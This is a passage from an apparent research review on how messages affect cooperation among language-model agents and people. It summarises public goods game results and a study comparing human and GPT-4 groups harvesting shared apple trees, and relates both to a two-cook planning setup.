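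Messages can also backfire in that game. In its standard version, the pot grows by 60% and the four players share it equally, so a player who puts in one token gets back only 0.4. Among the open models, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 tokens to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou report that players who announced good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the pot was multiplied by four instead, a contributor got the whole token back, which removed the conflict of interest. Messages then raised contributions from 55% to 100%, and payoffs rose too. Two cooks with a shared score are closer to this second case.

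### What people and models use messages for

Players who can talk to each other do not necessarily make agreements. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game of harvesting apples from six trees. Apples grow back faster when more are left, and a tree disappears for good once somebody takes its last apple. Each group also faced random losses of apples and a program that harvested without restraint.

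The researchers tested both kinds of group with and without messages, and scored how well each group maintained the apples, the trees and a fair distribution despite these setbacks. People did better than the models in both conditions. Messages helped the models considerably, though not enough to reach the human level, and helped people only a little. Even when they couldn't talk, people tended to leave the last apple on a tree, while the models usually ended up stripping every tree.

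In the groups that could communicate, people spoke during play and pressed a key to label each message as one of six types. The GPT-4 agents wrote short texts and used the same types. Both mostly shared information about their surroundings, though people did so more than the models. People also asked more questions, while a larger share of the models' messages described their own next actions.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also found that human and model messages formed separate clusters when a program compared their meanings. They suggest that this could make it harder to develop shared ways of coordinating. But the people spoke Spanish and the models wrote English, so the separation may partly reflect differences between the languages, or between speech and writing. The study never put people and models in the same group, so it did not test whether they understand each other.

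Both kinds of group rarely proposed a joint strategy, made an agreement or discussed whether an agreement was working. HAPLAN requires these exchanges before each round. The players here were busy harvesting and partly in competition, so they may have had less time and less reason to make agreements than two cooks who plan a round together. A message such as "I'm going to the left tree" still helps a partner avoid a collision, but it doesn't settle who will look after that tree next time.
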